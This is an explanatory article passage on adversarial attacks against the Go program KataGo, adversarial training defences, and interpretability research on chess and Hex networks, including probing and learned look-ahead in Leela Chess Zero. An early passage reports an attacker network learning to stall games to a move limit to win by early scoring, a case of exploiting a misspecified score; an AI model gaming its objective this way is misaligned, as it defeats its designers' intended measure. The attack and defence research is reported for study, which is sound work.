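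*Positional adversarial training*, another page from the project, follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first gave away two stones at move 206, when doing so was harmless. The same mistake revived one of the attacker's groups at move 344 and another at move 366, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points. The error is odd because KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, giving away the stones would have gained nothing.

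Training this attacker also produced a small example of a misspecified score. The researchers ended any game that reached 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until 59% of them hit the limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to win by stalling, since a position that would lose if played out can win if scored early. Counting games that hit the limit as losses cut their share to 22%, and scoring them as worse than any normal loss cut it to zero.

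Pelrine also carried out the gift attack by hand, but only when KataGo played with a single visit; his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. With the December ring attack, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. He won by threatening another capture just when KataGo had its last chance to save its ring. The larger ring was easier, and he used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failures.

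### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to keep KataGo strong at ordinary Go, so he gave the ring positions a small share of training. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength and trained much more heavily against attacks. They began with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned the victim until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they fine-tuned the attacker against the new victim.

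Each victim soon beat the attacker from the previous round in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating older attackers. It rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent played like a beginner, and it lost far more often with very little search.

The ninth attacker tested the final defence, and no victim trained against it. It won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, and still won 42% when the victim searched sixteen times as much, at 65,536 visits. Its training used 26% as much computing as the victim's. The attackers varied the size and location of the ring and especially the shape of the small group inside it. A person who knew how to beat one attacker would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

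The ninth attacker had developed alongside the victims, so the researchers also trained two others that had never played the earlier victims. One started from the early version that did not build rings, and it learned to build them anyway. The victim's stones in these rings included pairs separated by a one-point gap, normally a safe connection because a player can answer any attempt to cut it. When the attacker threatened to cut a pair, the victim filled the gap, which used up a liberty that the ring needed. The attacker captured the ring on the next move, although the victim could have saved it by capturing one of the many stones the attacker had left exposed. At 512 visits, this attacker won 81% of games using 5% of the victim's computing, and the other won 91% using 9%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%.

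The defence helped against attackers that started from outside, at least when the victim searched deeply. How much it helped is hard to tell because attacker training is erratic. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly, which made the victims look robust, but the ninth attacker beat all nine victims. The weak attackers had probably got stuck in training, so a failed attempt to train an attacker is poor evidence that no attack exists.

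The defence also weakened the network's ordinary play. The final victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. A perfect player faces no trade-off between strength and robustness, but this network lost some strength as it became more robust.

Encouragingly, defending against a fixed attack takes relatively little computing. The nine defences took 282 days of computing in total, and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues infer that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover all possible attacks, if researchers could produce varied attackers with less computing. They also suggest letting the defended program keep learning while an attacker tries to exploit it. In all their tests the program stayed frozen while the attacker trained, so the attacker could always adapt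 to the finished defence.

### A different kind of network

The Go programs known to misjudge rings probably all used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby points on the board, so information crosses the board in many small steps. A transformer, the design behind language models, can pass information directly between any two parts of the board. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

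Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which handles the board as a grid of small patches, for 563 days of computing. It learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the mistake from KataGo's. The project's page *Vision transformer* estimates that it matched the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner pattern. The same pattern had troubled earlier Go programs, and KataGo's developers had used hand-made positions to repair the problem.

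The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at the same setting. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

These results rule out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness, but they are weaker evidence about how robust a well-trained transformer would be. The transformer tested had about a seventieth of the training of KataGo's May 2024 network, and fine-tuning the attacker took about 410 days, nearly three-quarters of the victim's training. The researchers leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also report that a network combining both designs, the subject of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust on a set of ring positions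 than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### Why the weakness persists

Wu gave the most detailed explanation in February 2023, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network can learn to count a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a subtotal of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. This works if the group has ends. In a large ring the subtotals can keep circulating, so a ring with three liberties is counted as having six after two trips round and nine after three. The network then judges the ring strong when it is about to die. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu compares the method to walking along the group and counting until the group ends, which never happens in a ring.

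Wu had some evidence for this. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding stones no longer joined up, while the small group inside stayed surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared. He also found the same misjudgement in other programs trained in AlphaZero's style. But he had not confirmed the counting method inside a network, and he put his confidence in the general explanation at just over 70%.

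The transformer result weakens only part of this account. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. He also gave a reason for the error that does not depend on convolution, saying that a correct count needs extra memory to record the points already included, while the simpler count is right in more than 99.9% of natural games. A transformer could learn the simpler count for the same reason.

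Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. When a network plays only against itself, both sides overrate the ring in the same way, so neither has reason to surround it, and the games that would correct the error rarely occur.

Rarity cannot be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the victim's games were against an opponent that specialised in rings, yet an attacker could still beat the victim by changing the shape inside the ring. The network seems to have learned each attacker's rings more readily than rings in general. A commenter on the 2023 essay had expected something like this. He argued that a network unable to recognise rings in general would learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to them in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. The attacks did move around, but the victims did not forget, which Tseng and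 colleagues attribute to a training method that kept the games from all previous rounds in use.

Training against a varied population of opponents would test the self-play explanation more directly. So would methods that aim for unexploitable play from the start, such as the one DeepMind used for the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues recommend both approaches but did not try them.

### KataGo since 2024

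These findings date from 2024, although the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. The newest network the researchers attacked was from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the team left them out because attacking them would have required changes to its software. No one appears to have published an attempt to train an attacker against any later KataGo network.

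According to the 2026 notes for KataGo 1.16.5, a public training run is still improving the networks. Later that year KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger at essentially the same speed. Tseng's transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same computing per move, but that comparison no longer holds for the best Go networks. It is not known whether the new networks misjudge rings. Tseng's transformer did, but it had never trained on ring positions, and KataGo's newer networks probably have.

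## Finding human concepts inside chess and Go networks

Wu's explanation of the ring weakness is a claim about what happens inside a network. Playing against the program can't settle it, because different internal calculations can lead to the same move. Concept probing examines the network more directly, by testing whether its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position, contain a particular piece of information.

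McGrath and colleagues applied the method to AlphaZero's chess network. The network had learned without human games, so if its activations encoded king safety or the value of a bishop, it had not copied those concepts from people.

### How to build a probe

In this work, a concept is any quantity that a program can calculate from a position. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. Others are numbers, many of them from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the chess engine. Its handwritten evaluation function adds up separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and so on. Later versions are stronger, but in 2020 Stockfish replaced most of this function with a small neural network. This work uses the old terms because chess players can understand them, as does *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela Chess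 Zero.

The researchers took positions from recorded human games and ran them through AlphaZero's network. For each position they stored the activations of one layer, which form 256 grids of eight squares by eight, or 16,384 numbers. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the concept from those numbers. If zₙ is the list of activations for position n, and cₙ is the concept's true value there, the regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

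(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first part is the average squared error over N positions. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Suppose λ is 0.1 and adding one more activation with a weight of 0.5 would reduce the average error by 0.02. The penalty would rise by 0.05, so the total is lower without that activation. The resulting probe is sparse, meaning it relies on relatively few activations.

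A regression with thousands of weights can memorise its examples, so the researchers scored each probe on positions it had not seen. For numerical concepts the score is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²

where ĉₙ is the prediction and c̄ the average true value. If the material differences in four positions are −3, 0, 0 and 3 pawns, and the probe predicts −2, 0, 1 and 3, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 18. The score is 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers measured how far the probe's accuracy rose above chance.

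They repeated this for every layer and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The paper plots the results for each concept as a surface over network depth and training time, and calls this a what-when-where plot.

### What AlphaZero's network encoded, and when

Probes could predict many human concepts from the trained network. The results for Stockfish 8's total score follow a common pattern. Early in training, the probe does badly at every depth. Its accuracy then rises steeply over some tens of thousands of training steps, out of about a million in all. Accuracy also rises with depth through roughly the first half of the network and improves little after that, which suggests that the network needs several layers of calculation before the information is easy to read.

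Predictions of Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations were never perfect. The positions with the largest errors included a group in which a queen could be captured immediately. Stockfish 8's evaluation function counts the pieces on the board and relies on search to account for upcoming captures, but AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected the capture. So poor predictions can mean either that the network lacks a concept or that it evaluates the position better than Stockfish 8's function does.

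A second regression predicted the value head's output from human concepts. When the only inputs were the differences between the two sides' counts of each piece, the fitted piece values settled close to those in chess textbooks, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Material explained much of the value head's output early in training, and mobility and king safety gained influence later.

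Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between checkpoints without using a probe. In his judgement, the network had only a crude sense of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one by 32,000. By 64,000 steps it had improved mainly in king safety. At 128,000 it was better at judging which attacks would succeed, and it often accepted pieces that the 64,000-step version had sacrificed unsoundly. This is one expert's reading of the games, but it gives roughly the same order of learning as the regressions.

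Opening play changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's network gave all first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted the advance of the king's pawn to e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. While AlphaZero narrowed its first moves to a few, human players broadened theirs. In the earliest recorded games almost everyone began with e4, and over the following centuries players added moves of the queen's pawn, the c-pawn and the king's knight. Separate training runs could also settle on different main replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, so self-play does not always lead to the same preferences.

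### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. The input contains the whole position, so a powerful enough probe could in principle compute any chess concept from it without help from the network. This is why McGrath and colleagues used linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations.

But even a linear probe can compute some concepts by itself. One of AlphaZero's input grids marks each of the player's knights with a 1. The sum of its 64 entries is the number of knights, and a weighted sum over all the piece grids gives the exact material balance. A probe could therefore read material from the raw input even if the network had learned nothing. The untrained and barely trained checkpoints are a useful control because anything a probe can read from them does not depend on training.

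Concepts also overlap. Material is usually the largest term in Stockfish's total score, so a probe that detected only material would still predict the total fairly well.

Finally, a network may encode a concept without using it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* avoids this problem by measuring preferences. It takes the move probabilities implied by each layer of Leela's network and calculates how much those moves would change a concept on average. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 and 30% to one that worsens it by 0.1, the average change is +0.11. This shows whether the network's preferred moves tend to improve or worsen king safety, though the network may prefer them for another reason.

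### Hex: testing whether a concept is used

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and there are no captures or draws. On the study's nine-by-nine board, Black tries to connect the top to the bottom and White the left to the right. The program plays well, but the study does not compare it with strong human players.

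Hex players learn to recognise patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two non-adjacent stones of the same colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player connects the stones by filling the other. The researchers chose nine such concepts and generated 2,500 boards for each, some with the pattern and some with its stones scattered at random.

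They used a stricter control than an untrained network. They shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information on each board but made its patterns meaningless in Hex. They then trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards. Selectivity is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones. If probes recognised bridges with 92% accuracy on real boards and 70% on shuffled ones, for example, selectivity would be 22 points. Probes easily detected two patterns that occur along the edge of the board, but with low selectivity, perhaps because these patterns can appear in so few places.

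To test the program's play, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which the opponent would win unless the program replied correctly. By the end of training, the program used all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and still wasted moves on dead or captured cells in 25% of the tests. The training score does not penalize wasted moves in a game that is already won or lost, so training does little to remove them.

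The program began to pass the tests of play before the probes began to improve. It also passed them with search before the network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues infer that a concept appears first in the search and later in the network, which is trained to match the search. This order fits AlphaZero's training method, but the point at which a probe first improves depends on the chosen threshold, here a 5% rise over the starting value. The researchers did not alter the network's representation of a concept to see whether its play changed. In every test, the correct reply stops a chain that is about to win, so a program might pass by learning to stop such chains without learning the separate patterns.

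Concepts that decide the game at once were easiest to read in the last layers, and concepts that matter later in the game were easiest to read in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar arrangement in the AlphaZero chess plots, where being in check appears deeper in the network than material balance. According to a later paper on Stockfish, Tomlin and colleagues found a related difference in Go networks, where probes read simple patterns of stones best from the earlier layers and ideas taken from human commentary best from the later ones.

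### Stockfish: checking the probes against playing strength

Stockfish is a useful subject because it has had both a hand-written evaluation function and a neural one. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the neural version and compared it with the hand-written one. The network put more emphasis on dynamic features of a position and evaluated king safety differently.

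The same researchers, Pálsson and Björnsson, then asked in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) whether a high probe score means that a concept is important to the program. They removed from the training data every position in which only one player had a queen, trained a new network on the rest, and measured how much weaker it was. They did the same for positions where only one player had a pair of bishops, of knights or of rooks, and for positions where each side had one bishop and the two stood on opposite colours. They invented a sixth concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, to be irrelevant.

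Linear probes are a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) describes probe results and importance as "only moderately correlated". He recommends more complex probes, such as small neural networks, and probing networks from which a concept has been withheld.

This recommendation goes against McGrath and colleagues' reason for choosing linear probes. A simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, while a complex one may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. The disagreement probably comes partly from differences between the networks. Stockfish's is small and has few layers, so it likely compresses its concepts more tightly than AlphaZero's does. The comparison covers only a handful of concepts, and removing every position with a queen advantage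 changes more in the training data than that one concept. The researchers checked for unintended damage by estimating how each network valued the different pieces.

### Starting from the network instead of the concept

Probes can only test for concepts that researchers have already listed. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead split a network's calculations into small parts and then asked what each part meant. The network came from Leela Chess Zero and is a transformer that plays at about grandmaster level without any search.

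Individual activations in such a network are hard to interpret, because many ideas share the same numbers. The researchers therefore trained substitutes for the network's layers. For one type of layer, the substitute takes the layer's input x and computes

z = Top-K(W x + b)

ŷ = D z + d

where z is a long list of features, and Top-K keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The substitute must reproduce the original layer's output, ŷ, from those few active features. A similar substitute handles the attention layers, which pass information between squares. Each feature can be active or inactive on each of the 64 squares.

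To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed a meaning, and wrote a rule that a program could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of all squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active. If a feature is active on 100 squares, 67 of which satisfy the rule, and 670 squares satisfy the rule in total, precision is 67% and recall is 10%.

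| Rule for the square or position | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight stands here | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The opposing queen threatens mate in one here | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The player's queen or rook could give check here | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The network's predicted value is above 0.8 | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
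| The network's preferred move starts here | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Simple features match their rules almost perfectly, and tactical ones match less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to splitting, in which the network uses several narrow features where the rule describes one broad category. The 67% precision for mate threats is more impressive than it looks, because very few squares in an ordinary game satisfy that rule. The researchers call the fourth feature a checkmate target, but its rule tests only for a possible check, so the test does not fully support the label.

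The published features are a selection, so the table can't show what share of the network people can interpret. Three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100, scored how consistent the features seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Features of the first type averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's neurons. Some features remained uninterpretable, and language models did not label features reliably.

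The researchers also measured how much each feature affected a move's probability by removing the feature's contribution. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of the features that appeared on at least one list. This overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.4% when it had no strong preference. Different candidate moves are therefore mostly supported by different features.

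### A missed mate in one

In one position White can give checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook that would otherwise defend the pawn. Without search, Leela's network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for another queen move. A short search would very likely find the mate, since any simulation that tried the move would end in a win.

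Lin and colleagues traced the calculation by changing features and running the network again. Three attention features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%. Pushing the features to the opposite of their normal effect lowered it to 0.7%, although this puts the network in a state it is unlikely to reach by itself. Another feature, for squares that the opposing rook defends, was active on g7 and correctly inactive on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

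The network therefore had the relevant information, but White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, lowered the probability of the mating move. Removing the pawn raised that probability to 91.7%. Leaving it in place and switching off only the feature that detected it on g2 had almost the same effect, raising the probability to 90.6%.

These two experiments agree well on where the error comes from, but the proposed reason is less certain. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn made the network treat White's queen as protected and White's king as less in need of urgent action, so it gave too much weight to defence. However, weakening the feature linked to exchanging queens raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, and altering a feature for threats against the king lowered the probability of the preferred pawn capture by 3.2. Removing the pawn's feature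 had raised the probability of mate by about 62 points, so most of the effect must pass through something else. The researchers also studied only one network design and chose the case themselves.

### Why exact answers matter for alignment

Alignment researchers want to read a system's goals and beliefs from its activations, because a capable system might behave well for the wrong reasons. In most domains they can't be sure they have read them correctly. Building a probe for deception in a language model requires examples of deception, and people may disagree about which examples qualify. In chess, a program can label millions of positions without error by whether they contain a mate threat. Researchers can also delete a pawn and see whether the network's choice changes, or withhold a concept from the network and count the games it loses.

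Board games are therefore a place to test interpretability methods. Comparing probe results with actual playing strength showed that linear probes can misjudge a concept's importance, and this comparison is much harder to make for a general model. A method that misleads researchers on board games deserves little trust where nobody can check its results. Even a method that works on them has passed only an easier test, because a chess network has no representation of the people probing it.

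The labels used to train probes are more exact for some concepts than for others. Whether a queen is under attack is a fact about the board, but a king-safety score is an estimate by Stockfish 8, a weaker player than AlphaZero. Probes for human concepts also miss concepts that people have never named, which researchers must find by other methods. The moves that follow a position are recorded exactly, so researchers can also test whether a network's activations contain information about moves that have not yet been played.

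## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero looks ahead by searching, as AlphaZero does, but its network might also look ahead without search when it evaluates a single position. Its layers might compute what the opponent will reply and what to play after that. Or the network might only respond to patterns in the current position, for instance by favouring any knight move that attacks two pieces at once.

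Learned patterns and look-ahead would often produce the same move in familiar positions, but they could differ in new ones. A pattern is reliable only where it held in training. KataGo's way of judging large groups, for example, worked in nearly every natural game but failed on groups that formed a ring. Look-ahead should keep working in positions that never came up in training, because it calculates the consequences of moves. Predicting how a system will behave in a new situation therefore requires knowing which of the two it relies on.

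Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a calculation in Leela's network. They switched off the search, so the network had to choose each move in one pass. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller Leela network has ratings above 2600 on Lichess, a free chess site. The researchers place it clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs, so their evidence comes from a strong but not superhuman player.

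The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. At the end, it scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Positions too hard for pattern-matching

Even people play many positions without calculating, so the researchers needed positions where calculation was likely. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, positions from human games where only one move keeps the advantage. Each puzzle comes with the best line of play for both sides. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the third move of a line is the second turn of the player who moves first.

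The researchers used a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million, to remove puzzles that simple patterns can solve. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line. They also dropped it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network to represent the solution to a puzzle it fails to solve. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles where the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

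In 83% of the puzzles that passed this filter, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move. This is usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent takes it.

### Activation patching on one position

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, something about the rook move should influence its choice of the knight move. Activation patching can test this:

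1. Run the network on the real board. It prefers the knight move.
2. Run it on an altered board and store all the activations. Here the alteration is on h6, between h4 and the black king, so a rook on h4 no longer gives mate.
3. Run it on the real board again, but pause after one layer, say layer 10, and overwrite the 768 activations for one square, say h4, with the stored ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new probability of the knight move with the original one.

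If the probability falls, the activations on h4 at that layer carried information that the choice depended on. Repeating the procedure for every square and layer shows where the important information is. In this position, the most sensitive square in the early layers is h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to move.

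The result depends on how the researchers alter the board. A crude change, such as removing the knight, would disturb almost everything and reveal nothing about look-ahead. Instead, they generated a few hundred small changes for each puzzle, each adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the solution to less than 10% but hardly affected the weak network. These changes matter mainly to a player that follows the line to its end.

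They measured each effect in log-odds. If p is the probability of the correct move,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

In layer 10, overwriting the destination of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15. If the network initially gave the correct move a probability of 50%, the drop would lower it to 13%. An initial probability of 80% would fall to 38%.

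For comparison, the researchers recorded the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. Using the largest effect favours these squares, so the gap is good evidence that the third move's destination is special.

### From the later move to the earlier one

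Information about the rook on h4 can help the network choose the knight move only if that information reaches g6. Leela's network is a transformer with 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

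The researchers then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. The researchers identified 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move would bring a rook to h4, for example, they blocked the information leaving h4 in the rook heads, except towards the square the rook comes from. The network could then still represent the move itself, but not what the rook would attack afterwards. They tested this on puzzles whose best line continues beyond the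 third move, and in 60% of them the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's destination from the activations. It scores each square y by combining that square's activations h(y) with those of the first move's destination, h(t₁):

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c

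U and V are learned matrices, c is a constant, and the probe guesses the square with the highest score. The formula is modeled on the calculation of an attention weight. Applied after layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters was right in only 15%. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece will come from.

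The patching result shows that the choice depends on activations at a future square, and the probe shows that the activations identify that square. Together they are stronger evidence of look-ahead than either is alone. But Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know precisely how the network computes the future moves. They studied a single line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. The positions they used are unusually complex, and chess may reward look-ahead more than most domains do.

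The effects were also generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, and zeroing the special weight in head 12 mattered less there than zeroing the other 4,095. The patching results showed little sign of the opponent's reply. The researchers are not sure why, but the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much calculation.

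### Further ahead, and more than one line

Cruz (2025) extended the analysis on the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He used about 22,000 puzzles for lines of three and five moves, 2,200 for lines of seven moves, and 609 for positions with two plausible lines.

Patching the destination square of the fifth move, the player's third turn, lowered the probability of the correct first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had no strong effect.

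The strength of the effects depended heavily on the kind of position. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal when the player gave up a piece on each of the first two turns and then moved somewhere else. It hardly mattered when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved, perhaps because such a capture takes little foresight. In layer 12, head 12 was most important in lines that led to checkmate, while head 17 was more important in other lines.

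These regularities could reflect true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The same arrangement of squares tended to produce similar effects at moves one to three, three to five and, less consistently, five to seven. This suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different depths, as calculation would require. But a mechanism that works well for sacrifices and mates and poorly elsewhere also looks like a set of specialised patterns. Cruz says he cannot determine which explanation is right, and suggests testing the network on positions absent from its training or on chess with slightly changed rules.

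He also tested how the network handles several lines. He selected 609 puzzles, from more than four million on Lichess, in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how each line would continue. He then patched the destination of the third move in one line and measured the probability of the first move in the other. Disrupting one line's continuation often made the network more likely to choose the other line. So information about both continuations affects the choice, as it would if the network weighed them against each other. However, the effects were smaller than for a single line, and the groups he plotted had only 36 to 111 puzzles each. The experiment does not show how the network combines the two lines, or whether it assigns each a value.

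### Solutions that disappear before the output

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes thousands of puzzles in which the network computes the winning line but does not play the winning move. The researchers examined which moves each layer favours, using the same layer-by-layer probabilities that underlie their measure of concept preferences. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result through the network's policy head. This gives a full list of move probabilities, as if the network had stopped at that layer.

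In a tournament between these truncated networks, strength rose with depth. The version with no layers was rated 351, those cut off in the middle layers about 1,000 to 1,100, the one missing only the last layer 1,670, and the full network 2,268. On some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the solution first, but the final output ranked another move above it. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

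In one of them, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, and Stockfish judges every other move to be losing. The probabilities of three queen moves changed like this:

| Network stopped after | Capture on f1 (mates) | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Layer 9 | 56.1% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
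| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The capture was already the network's top move after the first layer, which cannot have calculated much, so an early solution may come partly from a simple bias toward captures. To test whether look-ahead contributed, the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and compared the results with those on 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They applied the same kind of filter to both sets, but for the forgotten puzzles they also required the network to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

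The look-ahead results were similar to before, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The third move's destination was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example, setting the special weight in head 12 to zero cut the probability of the mating move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

How much the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead is less certain. The researchers looked at 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the solution was still the top move just before the last layer. Setting the special weight to zero cost the solution its top rank in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights instead. The 29.9% is a lower bound, since the information can travel by other routes. The result shows that look-ahead was necessary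 in a substantial minority of these puzzles but doesn't settle whether it was necessary in the rest.

### A check against the value head and the search

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This gives some support to the idea that the network can identify the right answer, but only after the move has been made. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. In the mating example, the figure rose from 1.4% to 99.8%. Before the move, both the network's move choice and its value estimate missed the win, so it would be wrong to say that one part of the network had identified the win while another rejected it.

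The researchers also checked whether the training target was at fault, since a network trained to match Leela's search would learn to undervalue these sacrifices if the search undervalued them. They ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and in 99.4% of the puzzles the correct move received the most visits. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have pushed the network towards the solution. Like the mouse that ran to the corner, the network was trained with a correct score but learned a habit that suited its training positions and failed on others, though these results don't require it to have a different goal.

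### The shift towards safe moves

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and roughly three-quarters began with a check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The researchers then used 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games to apply their measure of concept preferences to four of Stockfish 8's terms, which cover the safety of each side's king and the threats each side makes. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Lin and colleagues had also blamed too much weight on defence, but only in a single case, the missed mate in one.

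To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations:

h′ = h + α · m · v

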